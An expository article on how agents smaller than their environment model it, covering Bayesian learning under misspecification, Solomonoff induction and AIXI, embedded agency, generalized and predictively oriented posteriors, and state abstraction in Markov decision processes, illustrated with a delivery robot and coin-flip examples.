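# World models for bounded agents: how an agent smaller than its environment represents it, learns about it and handles uncertainty

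## Why an agent cannot hold an exact model of the world it is part of

A world model is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will bring about. Classical theories of rational belief put no limit on the size of this model. They describe an agent that can list every way the world might be, work out what follows from each possibility and adjust its probabilities as evidence comes in. People, animals, robots and computer programs cannot fully do any of this. They are bounded agents, with limited memory or computing time, and embedded agents, physical parts of the world they are trying to predict. Research on world models for bounded agents studies what can replace the full list of possibilities, what the agent loses by using the substitute, and how it should learn when every description of the world it can consider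 is partly wrong. The work comes from decision theory, learning theory, statistics and agent foundations, a small field that looks for mathematical accounts of what agents are and how they reason.

### A robot in a building

Suppose the agent is a delivery robot in an office building. Its environment is everything that determines what it observes, including the walls, the lifts and the staff. The robot's own battery, camera and processor are also part of the environment, since a dusty lens, for example, changes the picture. Every minute the robot picks an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. Its history is the record so far, $a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_to_t$. A policy is a rule that gives a next action for every possible history. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given any history and next action.

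A fire door stands on the robot's shortest route to the post room. Under hypothesis A the door is open on 90% of mornings, under hypothesis B on 50%. The probabilities that the robot gives to A and B before it has any evidence are its prior, here one half each. After evidence $e$ it revises its belief in a hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

If the robot finds the door open on the first morning, its belief in A rises from 0.50 to about 0.64. The numerator for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the denominator is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

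Log loss scores each of the robot's forecasts as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On that first morning the robot's overall forecast for an open door was 0.70, so its loss is about 0.5 bits if the door is open and about 1.7 bits if it is shut.

Regret measures how much worse the robot's actions turn out than those of a stated comparison policy over the same period, so a regret figure can be interpreted only if the comparison policy is known. Suppose trying the door takes two minutes when it is open and eight when it is shut, because the robot has to turn back, while the long way round always takes five. Over 100 mornings, 90 of them with the door open, the policy of always trying the door takes 260 minutes. A robot that began cautiously and took 275 minutes has a regret of 15 minutes against that policy. Against the policy of always going the long way,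 which takes 500 minutes, the same robot has a regret of minus 225 minutes.

Bayes' rule guarantees a bound on log loss under few assumptions. The robot's probability for a run of evidence $e$ is the average of its hypotheses' probabilities for $e$, weighted by the prior. It is therefore at least $\pi(h)\cdot h(e)$ for any hypothesis $h$, where $\pi(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$ and $h(e)$ is the probability of $e$ under $h$. Taking logarithms shows that the robot's total log loss can exceed that of $h$ by at most $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$. If $h$ has a prior of one half, this bound is one bit, however many mornings the run covers.

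The proof does not assume that A or B is true. The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses with positive probability is called realizability, and its failure is called misspecification. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a statistical model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. If a caretaker props the fire door open on delivery days, A and B are both false, and so is every other hypothesis with a fixed rate. The robot's total log loss still stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's loss, but many other things people want from beliefs, such as sensible estimates of hidden causes, are no longer guaranteed.

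### The unbounded ideal

With only two hypotheses, the robot is not guaranteed to forecast better than the better one. Solomonoff induction is the extreme remedy, since it considers every hypothesis that a computer could run. It starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feeds it coin flips in place of a program. The flips produce a given program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs get more weight than long ones. The resulting distribution over outputs is the Solomonoff prior. The guarantee still applies, so the total log loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of any predictor that can be written as a 1,000-bit program, however long the forecasting continues.

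Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards to this prior. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program representing a possible environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to this sequence of actions with exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$. AIXI multiplies that total weight by the total reward from now to the final step $m$. It then works back from the final step to the present, summing over possible observations and choosing the best action at each step.

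In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate an agent separate from its environment with Alexei, a man playing a video game. His only connections to the game are the screen and the controller. He can keep the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, described the agent in the same way on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that classical reinforcement learning reduces it to an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world around it.

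AIXI is larger than any environment it considers, in the sense that every environment on its list is a computable program, while AIXI itself is not computable. Computing the last sum would require knowing what every program outputs, including those that run forever without producing anything, and no algorithm can identify these in general. A world with a second AIXI in it is therefore, in general, not on the list.

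Even a finite version of the ideal agent does far more computing than any world it considers. An agent that considers only programs of up to 100 bits, and runs each for the same fixed time, must run about $2.5\times10^{30}$ programs. It therefore does about $2.5\times10^{30}$ times as much computing as any one of its candidate worlds.

One can defend such ideals as physicists defend frictionless planes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* argues that theorists should first settle the standard for an agent without limits, then judge real agents by how near they come to it. Demski and Garrabrant do not object to an ideal that nobody can run, but they argue that AIXI gets its results from features that an embedded agent lacks altogether, so an approximation of AIXI would not solve the embedded agent's problems. The known results about AIXI support their argument.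 Its prediction loss stays bounded without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses, but the existing proofs that it acts well all rely on that assumption.

### The size argument and its weak premise

In *Embedded Agency*, Alexei's counterpart is Emmy, who lives inside the universe she acts on and is made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant wrote the web version, *Embedded World-Models*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It argues that Emmy cannot have an exact model of her universe, and summarizes the point as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

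1. An exact model of the environment represents every detail of it.
2. The environment includes the agent's own hardware.
3. So an exact model represents every detail of the agent, including the memory that holds the model.
4. A representation of every detail of a thing takes up at least as much room as the thing.
5. The agent needs some of its room for other work, such as sensing and choosing actions.
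6. So the model does not fit.

The argument depends on the premise that a part has no room for an exact description of the whole, which is false if taken literally. A description can be far shorter than what it describes, as when "forty floors, all like this one" describes a tower. A part can also need a longer description than the whole. A few lines of code can generate every possible 400-page book, while specifying one particular book may take 400 pages. If a world's laws and starting state are simple enough, its exact description might fit easily into the memory of an agent inside it.

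Self-reference does not rule out an exact model either. A program can print its own source code. Such a program, called a quine, stores a template of itself as a string with a gap in it, then prints the template with the gap filled by that same string in quotation marks. The string contains no copy of itself, so there is no infinite regress. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique in an example about choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. They write the agent and its universe as two short programs, each able to refer to the other's source, so the agent has an exact model of a world that contains it.

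Suppose the robot has $n$ bits of memory and the rest of the building can be in any of $2^m$ states. If the building houses a thousand computers, each with as much memory as the robot, $m$ is at least a thousand times $n$. The robot's memory has only $2^n$ states, so however it encodes the building, each memory state has to stand for $2^{m-n}$ different building states on average.

The counting argument is narrower than the slogan about the agent's head. It rules out a robot whose memory would match its building exactly whatever state the building was in. It allows a robot that happens to hold an exact description of the one building it is in, if that building has a short description. But a robot that has to learn where it is needs something close to the memory that the argument rules out, and it also needs room in memory for the other possibilities.

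Better data structures can make an exact model much smaller, but not small enough to fit inside the agent. If the building has 100 doors, each open or shut, a table of all their joint states has $2^{100}$ rows, while a causal diagram in which each door depends on at most two others needs at most 400 numbers. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* notes that with reasonably sparse connections, the diagram grows in proportion to the size of the world, while the table grows exponentially. But a diagram that grows in proportion to the world is still too big to store in one small part of it.

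### Having a description and knowing what follows from it

Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might contain the right model of it. Their example agent, Emmy, might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They add that this falls short of knowledge in the Bayesian sense, which includes everything that follows from an agent's beliefs.

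Storage and computation can come very far apart. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked what it would take to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. Anyone can write down 140 sentences. The number of ways to mark them true or false is $2^{140}$, about $1.4\times10^{42}$, and by the figures that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to get through them. (The entry calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.)

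An embedded agent also faces a time constraint. Suppose the robot has a perfect description of the building, itself included. At 9:00 it starts to simulate the building step by step, aiming to know by 9:05 what state the building will be in at 9:10. Because the simulated building contains the robot, the robot has to reproduce every step of its own computing from 9:00 to 9:05 and then simulate five more minutes of the building, all on the same processor and by 9:05. If reproducing a step takes at least one step, it cannot finish in time. It can make exact forecasts in advance only where a shortcut lets it skip steps. For example, it can calculate where a clock's hands will be in a year without simulating every tick. There is no general reason to expect that every part of the world allows such a shortcut.

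### Three shortfalls

An embedded agent can therefore fall short in three ways, which are easy to confuse because an agent usually falls short in all three.

The agent's hypotheses may not include the truth. For example, the robot considers only fixed rates for the fire door, 90% and 50%, while the caretaker follows the delivery calendar. The robot will never work this out by thinking more about those two rates, so it needs another hypothesis.

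An agent may also have the right hypothesis without having computed what it implies. Suppose the robot has the lift controller's exact program and a list of tomorrow's calls. These determine where the lift will be at noon, but the robot does not know the answer until it has done the calculation. Uncertainty about the consequences of things an agent already accepts is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for it.

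A world can also react to the model. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a map shows a road that is still under construction, and the builders look at the map and lay the road so as to prove it wrong. In the office building, a manager might read the robot's forecast of which corridor will be empty and send the cleaners there. Even a mapmaker with unlimited paper and time would fail in this way, so the agent's limited size is not the cause. Forecasts that include some randomness partly avoid the problem.

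### Coarse models and partial models

What a bounded agent can hold is a simplification, and there are two quite different ways to simplify.

A coarse model merges distinct situations and predicts only a simplified version of events. The robot's floor plan, for example, has a node for each room and treats every position within a room as the same place. It may give a probability of 0.98 that the north door of the corridor leads the robot to the kitchen, but it cannot represent where in the kitchen the chairs are. It is still complete at the level of rooms and doors, because it gives a probability for every event that can be described in those terms.

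A partial model specifies some things about the world and leaves others unspecified. "The fire door is shut from ten at night until six in the morning" is a partial model. It gives no probability that the door is open at noon, even though "open at noon" can be expressed in its terms. Giving no probability is different from giving a probability of one half, because finding the door open at noon on 90 days out of 100 would be strong evidence against a forecast of one half. The partial model is compatible with any daytime pattern, including the caretaker's. The true building can therefore be among the possibilities the model allows, even if the robot could never describe that building in full. The drawback is that when the robot has to act by day, the model gives no single expected travel time through the door to compare with the long way round.

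Richard Ngo, in *explaining knightianism on one foot*, starts from the observation that any realistic agent is too small to model most of the wider world. He pictures its hypotheses as having "holes" in place of the things it cannot model or control, including smarter agents. The agent's uncertainty about what is in the holes is Knightian, meaning that it has no single probability distribution for it. A model can be both coarse and partial, as the robot's working model of the building almost certainly would be.

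### Two uses of "post-Bayesian"

An agent that gives up on a complete list of exact hypotheses no longer follows textbook Bayesianism. Two groups of researchers have also departed from it, for different reasons, and both can be called "post-Bayesian."

Statisticians regularly use the label "post-Bayesian". *Advances in post-Bayesian methods* (2025), a workshop in London, applies it to methods that keep the Bayesian handling of uncertainty but drop its restrictive assumptions. The organisers prefer it to the older "generalised Bayes" because they openly accept posteriors that Bayesian epistemology does not license. Jewson reviews several such methods. Some give the data less weight relative to the prior than Bayes' rule would, and others replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit. According to Lancaster University's *Masterclass 3*, a course held in June 2026, the motivation came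 from deep learning and large datasets, which exposed weaknesses in the mathematical foundations of Bayesian statistics. The statistician in this literature is usually outside the system under study and can in principle get a better model or a bigger computer.

MIRI states that embedded agents, which are part of the world they model, are "non-Bayesian", since Bayesian learning requires an agent large enough at the outset to represent many complete worlds and then rule some of them out. In agent foundations, "post-Bayesian" covers theories of belief for agents that cannot store a true hypothesis or cannot compute what their hypotheses imply. Infra-Bayesianism addresses the first problem by replacing single probability distributions with sets of them, and Kosoy said on AXRP that she has a programme for applying it to embedded agency. Logical induction addresses the second by assigning probabilities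 to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

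## What Bayesian learning does when every hypothesis is false

Usually, every hypothesis a bounded agent can hold is wrong, as it was for the delivery robot with its two fixed rates for the fire door. If the agent applies Bayes' rule anyway, its forecasts will be nearly as good, by log loss, as those of its best hypothesis. Most of the other things people expect from Bayesian learning depend on realizability, and the example of a single coin shows how they fail without it.

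### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

An agent watches someone flip a fair coin. It considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 on every flip and that heads has probability 0.6 on every flip, and gives each a prior probability of one half.

For each flip, the agent's forecast is the average of the two hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by its current beliefs. The bound on the robot's log loss therefore applies here too. If $L_n$ is the total log loss over $n$ flips, then for every hypothesis $h$,

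$$L_n(\text{agent})\le L_n(h)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

because the agent gives the whole run at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. With priors of one half the bound is one bit, and it holds for every possible sequence of flips, even one that an adversary picks.

In this example, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the better hypothesis by exactly $1-\log_2(1+1.5^{-|D|})$ bits, where $D$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The excess is zero when the numbers of heads and tails are equal, 0.26 bits when they differ by one and 0.98 bits when they differ by ten, and it is always less than one bit.

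### Where the posterior goes

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. More generally, for independent observations, each one adds $\log_2(h_1(x)/h_2(x))$ to the log-odds of $h_1$ against $h_2$. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches

$$D_{KL}(P^*\|h_2)-D_{KL}(P^*\|h_1),\qquad D_{KL}(P^*\|h)=\sum_x P^*(x)\log_2\frac{P^*(x)}{h(x)}$$

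where $P^*$ is the true distribution. The KL divergence $D_{KL}(P^*\|h)$ is the expected extra log loss per observation from forecasting with $h$. If $h_1$ has the smaller divergence, its odds grow exponentially, whether or not it is true.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gave the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the set of hypotheses nearest the truth in KL divergence, which can have more than one member. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large families of hypotheses, with conditions on the size of the family and on how much prior probability lies near its best members.

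When a single hypothesis is closest to the truth, the agent becomes certain of it as data accumulate, however poor it is. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve. As the number of data points rose from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior narrowed around one line, even though no straight line can match a sine curve.

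In the coin example, two hypotheses tie at a KL divergence of 0.029 bits per flip from the truth, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk with no drift. After 10,000 flips the standard deviation of $D$ is 100, and a lead of 100 gives odds of $1.5^{100}$, about $e^{40}$ to one. After that many flips, the agent gives more than 95% probability to one of the two equally wrong hypotheses in about 94% of runs. The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, and each time the odds are exactly even again. This happens about 79 times on average in the first 10,000 flips, but the returns cluster, and half of all runs have none in the last 5,000 of those flips. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to any limiting distribution over the nearest hypotheses. MIRI points out a similar oscillation in an agent that puts an ordinary prior on mathematical statements and updates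 on proofs. Logical induction addresses this problem, among others.

The loss bound holds throughout. Suppose 5,050 of the 10,000 flips are heads. The 0.6 hypothesis has a total loss of about 10,265 bits and the agent about 10,266. But a forecaster who said 0.5 every time would have lost exactly 10,000 bits. The agent's own forecast before the first flip was 0.5, so it would have lost about 266 fewer bits if it had never updated.

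A near tie, which is less contrived than an exact one, causes the same trouble for a long time. If heads has probability 0.52, the 0.6 hypothesis is nearer the truth and the agent eventually settles on it. But after 625 flips, the agent still gives the 0.4 hypothesis more than 95% probability in about 9% of runs.

### What the bound leaves unprotected

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. After 10,000 flips, the coin-watching agent almost always gives heads a probability close to 0.4 or 0.6, but heads comes up half the time, so it is poorly calibrated.

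Calibration can fail even when the agent's best estimate is right. Suppose the agent now considers every possible rate of heads, including the true one, but a faulty camera records each flip twice. The agent treats the records as independent flips, so it believes it has twice as much evidence as it has. Its estimate of the rate still converges to one half, but its 95% intervals contain the true rate only about 83% of the time. More flips do not help, because the intervals and the errors shrink at the same speed. More generally, Jewson describes how, in regular problems, the misspecified posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the nearest hypothesis, but the width of the curve no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another.

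Estimates of latent variables, the unobserved quantities a model uses to explain its observations, can also be confidently wrong. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses are that the coin came from a mint whose coins land heads 40% of the time, or from one whose coins do so 60% of the time. The agent will usually become almost certain that one of these mints made the coin, even if neither did. Biologists face this problem when they reconstruct evolutionary trees from molecular sequences, because every candidate tree relies on a simplified model of how sequences change. Yang and Zhu (2018) found in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* that when the candidates are nearly equally wrong, the method tends to give one a high probability and reject the rest, which explains why published trees so often have spuriously high probabilities. *Introduction. Statistical and computational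 challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* summarizes the problem as confidence that grows faster than accuracy, and reports better results with new priors on the lengths of a tree's branches.

A false causal model can also give good forecasts. Suppose the robot notices that the fire door is open exactly when the corridor light is on, because the caretaker controls both. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that opening the door turns on the light or that turning on the light opens the door. Either can perfectly forecast the states of the door and light, but each gives the robot a false belief about what its own actions would do. If it believes the first and pushes the door open to get light, the corridor will stay dark.

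Bad beliefs lead to bad actions even when the agent cannot influence its environment. At every flip, the coin-watching agent can buy a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and another that pays a dollar on tails, for 55 cents each. It buys a ticket whenever its forecast for that side is above 0.55, which requires it to favor one hypothesis over the other by more than three to one. Over 10,000 flips it buys about 9,600 tickets on average and loses about $480. An agent certain of the 0.6 hypothesis from the start would lose about $500, so doing roughly as well as the best hypothesis does not keep the agent from losing money.

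When an agent's actions affect what it sees, the guarantee covers even less, because it applies only to forecasts about the results of actions the agent takes. A robot that is sure the fire door is always locked, and so never tries it, collects no evidence against that belief. It can keep taking a longer route forever, even if all its forecasts are correct.

### A regression that gets worse with more models

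Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that standard Bayesian methods can fail at linear regression, one of the most common tasks in statistics. Linear regression treats a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of inputs $X_1, X_2,\ldots$ plus random noise. In their main experiment, the learner had 51 nested models, which used from zero to 50 inputs, and a prior that favoured small models. Every model assumed that the noise has the same variance at all input values.

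The data broke only that assumption. For each data point the experimenters tossed a fair coin. On heads, all the inputs and $Y$ were exactly zero. On tails, each input was a random number from a standard normal distribution, and

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\text{noise}$$

with a noise variance of 1/20. The nearest distribution in KL divergence uses the right four inputs with the right weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over both kinds of point. It also gives the best possible predictions by squared error and correctly states how large its errors will be. By the folk version of Berk's theorem, the posterior should have found it.

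Over 30 runs at ordinary sample sizes, the posterior shifted towards models with more and more inputs, and its predictions of $Y$ were poor and overconfident. It recovered only with very large samples, and more slowly when the experimenters allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. In a control experiment with constant noise of variance 1/40, the same method did very well and the extra inputs did no harm.

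Over roughly the first hundred data points, the Bayesian forecasts had a lower total log loss than the nearest distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss measures how many bits it takes to encode the data. If the model and prior had been right, a lead as large as the one at about the ninetieth point would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$, or less than one in ten trillion. An agent that could check for such leads would have a warning that its model or prior was wrong.

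This happens because an average of hypotheses can differ greatly from each of them. All the candidate models make similar predictions where the inputs are zero and different ones elsewhere, so their average forecast is narrow at zero and wide further out. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single model in the set can represent. The average forecast therefore gets a good log loss, even though each model in it is bad and their average prediction of $Y$ is inaccurate. The coin is a simpler case, where 0.4 and 0.6 average to 0.5, a forecast neither hypothesis makes. The loss bound allows all of this because it only limits how much worse than a hypothesis the agent can do. In the first version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) therefore advise anyone who cares only about log loss to keep standard Bayes.

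It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call the setup "evilly chosen", and they did not prove that the failure would last forever with infinitely many inputs. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little scatter instead of sitting exactly at zero. In preliminary tests, Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting in records of maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and of air pollution in London. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model also had severe problems with the artificial data, so dropping the prior is not enough to avoid the problem.

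### Learning more slowly

The simplest repair gives the data less weight. A generalized posterior raises each hypothesis's probability for the evidence to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(h\mid e)\propto\pi(h)\,h(e)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. For the agent whose camera records every flip twice, $\eta=1/2$ is right because it cancels the double counting.

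For the two-hypothesis coin, a rate of $\eta = 0.1$ means each flip changes the odds by a factor of only 1.04. After 10,000 flips the typical odds are about 58 to one instead of $e^{40}$. The odds keep drifting, but reaching a given level takes $1/\eta^2$ times as many flips, so the typical odds reach $e^{40}$ after a million flips. The loss guarantee also loosens, from $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$ to $1/\eta$ times that amount, which for this agent is an increase from one bit to ten.

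Grünwald and van Ommen explain when a low learning rate $\eta$ works. Let $\tilde h$ be the nearest hypothesis. If the average of $(h(x)/\tilde h(x))^\eta$ over the true distribution is at most one for every rival $h$, the generalized posterior is identical to an ordinary Bayesian posterior over a modified set of hypotheses, one of which is true. The usual convergence theorems then apply. When heads has probability 0.52, every rate up to about 0.2 meets the condition. With a fair coin, no positive rate does, because the average of $1.5^\eta$ and $1.5^{-\eta}$ is greater than one for every positive $\eta$.

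The right learning rate depends on the truth, which the agent does not know. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods fails because they favour whichever rate gives the averaged forecasts the lowest log loss, and so favour the hypercompression that caused the problem. SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, goes through the data in order for each rate on a grid. Before each new point, it forms the generalized posterior from the earlier points, then calculates the expected log loss of forecasting the new point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It adds up these losses and picks the rate with the smallest total. A rate can score well only if most of the posterior is on hypotheses that predict well individually.

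In the regression experiment, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. It needed about twice as many data points as in the control experiment, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. SafeBayes does little for the coin because the two hypotheses have the same expected loss on every flip. Every learning rate therefore has the same expected score, and the one SafeBayes picks depends on chance.

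Even where a low rate works, it makes the posterior take longer to settle. SafeBayes also gives up some of the coherence of Bayes' rule. With a fixed rate, the agent reaches the same beliefs whether it updates on two batches of data in turn or together, but if new data changes the rate, it has to reweight everything it has already seen. Other methods set the rate by matching the posterior's width to the variation across repeated samples, but Jewson notes that a single rate cannot in general do this for every parameter at once. In supplementary material to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that neither generalized Bayes nor SafeBayes can handle every misspecification problem.

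### Replacing the log loss

Log loss is very sensitive to events to which a hypothesis assigns almost no probability. Suppose one hypothesis makes heads and tails equally likely and gives the coin a one-in-a-billion chance of landing on its edge. Another gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the edge one in a thousand. If the coin is fair and lands on its edge once, that flip multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by a million, even though its probabilities for heads and tails are less accurate. It takes about 650 ordinary flips, on average, to undo this.

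Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) offered a way to update on other losses, which Jewson makes the centre of his review. They start from the fact that the Bayesian posterior solves an optimization problem. Among all distributions $q$ over hypotheses, it minimizes

$$\sum_h q(h)\,\ell(h,e)+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

when $\ell(h,e)$ is the log loss of hypothesis $h$ on the evidence, with natural logarithms throughout. The first term rewards fit to the data, the second closeness to the prior. Nothing in the expression requires any hypothesis to be true, so one can put in another loss. The solution is always proportional to $\pi(h)\,e^{-\ell(h,e)}$, and if the losses add up over observations it does not matter whether the data arrives in one batch or several. The hypotheses need not even be probability models. Syring and Martin used this to estimate the smallest change in a medical measure that matters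 to patients, without modelling how the data came about.

Squared error is one alternative loss for the coin. The 0.6 hypothesis then has a loss of 0.16 on heads and 0.36 on tails, and the 0.4 hypothesis has the reverse. Each flip moves the log-odds by 0.2, compared with 0.41 under Bayes' rule, so the typical odds after 10,000 flips are still about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one. Any loss that treats heads and tails alike gives the two hypotheses the same expected loss, so the log-odds still follow a random walk.

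An agent that updates in this way has to choose both a loss and its scale. When the model is wrong, different losses lead to different hypotheses. The scale of the log loss is fixed because probabilities must add up to one, but most losses have no natural unit. If the loss is money, counting in cents instead of dollars makes every step in the log-odds a hundred times larger without changing which hypothesis is best. Jewson warns that nothing in the method guarantees that the resulting uncertainty means anything, so people usually add a learning rate and again have to decide how to set it.

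### Scoring the average forecast

Both repairs still look for the best individual hypothesis. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, look for the best average instead. In its log-loss version, their posterior minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\Big(\sum_h q(h)\,h(x_i)\Big)+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

This rule's objective differs from the Bayesian one only in that it averages over hypotheses inside the logarithm. It therefore minimizes the loss of the hypotheses' average forecast instead of the average of their individual losses.

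The change makes a large difference to the coin forecast. An agent that gives weight $q$ to the 0.6 hypothesis forecasts heads with probability $0.4+0.2q$. If 5,050 of 10,000 flips are heads, a weight of about 0.525 minimizes the objective and gives a forecast of 0.505. On the same flips, Bayes' rule gives odds of $e^{40}$ to one in favor of the 0.6 hypothesis and a forecast of 0.6. As the flips accumulate and the share of heads approaches one half, the weight that minimizes the objective also approaches one half, and the forecast approaches 0.5.

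McLatchie and colleagues call this case convex recovery, meaning that some average of the hypotheses equals the truth. They prove that, under regularity conditions, their method's forecast error then shrinks towards zero at a rate of about $\log n/\sqrt{n}$. If no average equals the truth but some average beats every individual hypothesis, their method forecasts better than Bayes and its loss-based variants once there is enough data. When one of the hypotheses is true, it does about as well as those methods. Averaging cannot help if the truth lies outside the range of the hypotheses. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, all the weight goes to the 0.6 hypothesis and the forecast stays at 0.6.

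One of their experiments is a regression version of the coin, in which the coefficient is randomly +2 or −2 for each data point. On new data, the predictively oriented posterior scored better than a loss-based posterior on log loss and two other measures. White and colleagues tried the approach on a simulation of a contaminant spreading through porous ground. They report that it estimated uncertainty better than the standard method, and describe the work as preliminary.

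The weights in such a posterior are closer to the share of the data that each hypothesis describes best, and no longer measure belief that a hypothesis is true. A weight of one half on the 0.6 hypothesis therefore does not mean that the hypothesis has an even chance of being true. The agent still has to pick a scoring rule and a learning rate. It also generally loses the simple rule for computing the next posterior from the current one and a new observation. With a coin, the agent need only count the heads, but in harder problems it may have to store its data and solve the optimization again, which is a serious drawback if it is short of memory. The theory also treats the data as draws from one fixed distribution, whereas an embedded agent's actions change what it sees.

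No repair has become standard. Jewson's review, dated March 2026, describes the field as new and fast-moving and says that no comprehensive survey of its methods existed before. It leaves out some recent developments, including predictive objectives. Jewson also observes that a better model would remove many of the problems. That would be easy for the coin. If the agent gave 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 a prior of one third each, its total loss could never exceed that of the true hypothesis by more than 1.6 bits, compared with the 266 bits it lost by leaving 0.5 out. But Jewson adds that a more flexible model can require too much computation or lose the structure that makes a simple one useful, and that even a very complex model may be misspecified. A bounded agent is also less able than a statistician to keep adding hypotheses.

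## What a coarse model may leave out and what it must keep

If every model that a bounded agent can hold is false, it matters what the model is wrong about. The delivery robot loses nothing by ignoring the pattern on the carpet, but it can lose a lot by ignoring a locked fire door. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act from rewards, have worked out which details an agent can drop and how much a bad simplification can hurt its performance. Researchers have more recently studied how much an agent must know about its environment to act well in it.

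### Merging states

Most of this work uses Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a reward $R(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, regardless of earlier states and actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted total of its rewards from that state on. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

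A state abstraction is a function $\phi:S\to\bar S$ from the detailed states to a smaller set. It merges states with the same value of $\phi$. To build a coarse model, the agent averages the rewards and transition probabilities of the merged states, weighting each state by how often it appears in the data.

Suppose the robot can be in the corridor or the post room, with the lights on or off, which makes four states. Each minute it can stay or move to the other place. If it stays in the post room, it sorts parcels and earns a reward of 1 with the lights on or 0.8 with them off, because its camera misreads some labels in the dark. Nothing else earns a reward. A robot that ignores the lights merges the four states into two, one for each place. If it has seen light and dark equally often, its coarse model gives sorting a reward of 0.9.

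A coarse model is quicker to learn because each merged state collects more of the agent's data. But *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) warns that coarseness does not measure the quality of an abstraction. Without a bound on the loss, the agent can be arbitrarily worse off.

### What merged states must have in common

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five kinds of abstraction by what states must have in common before the agent may merge them. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes what each kind guarantees. The table lists them from finest to coarsest. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates action values directly from experience.

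| What merged states share | Planning on the merged model | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of reaching each merged state, for every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| A best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the resulting policy is optimal |
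| A best action | Can fail | Can fail |

The condition in the first row, also called bisimulation, preserves the full dynamics between merged states. It lets the robot leave out the carpet pattern, which affects neither rewards nor movement. An agent that preserves only optimal action values can also leave out differences in what happens next, as long as they don't change those values.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the coarser kinds with an agent that crosses a small grid. The agent can also raise two numbers, a colour and a counter, but has no reason to. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. The agent therefore has to keep track of the colour to preserve every optimal action value, including those of bad actions. It needs only its two coordinates to preserve the best action and that action's value.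 The best action depends only on the horizontal coordinate, but an agent that plans using just that coordinate gets a bad policy.

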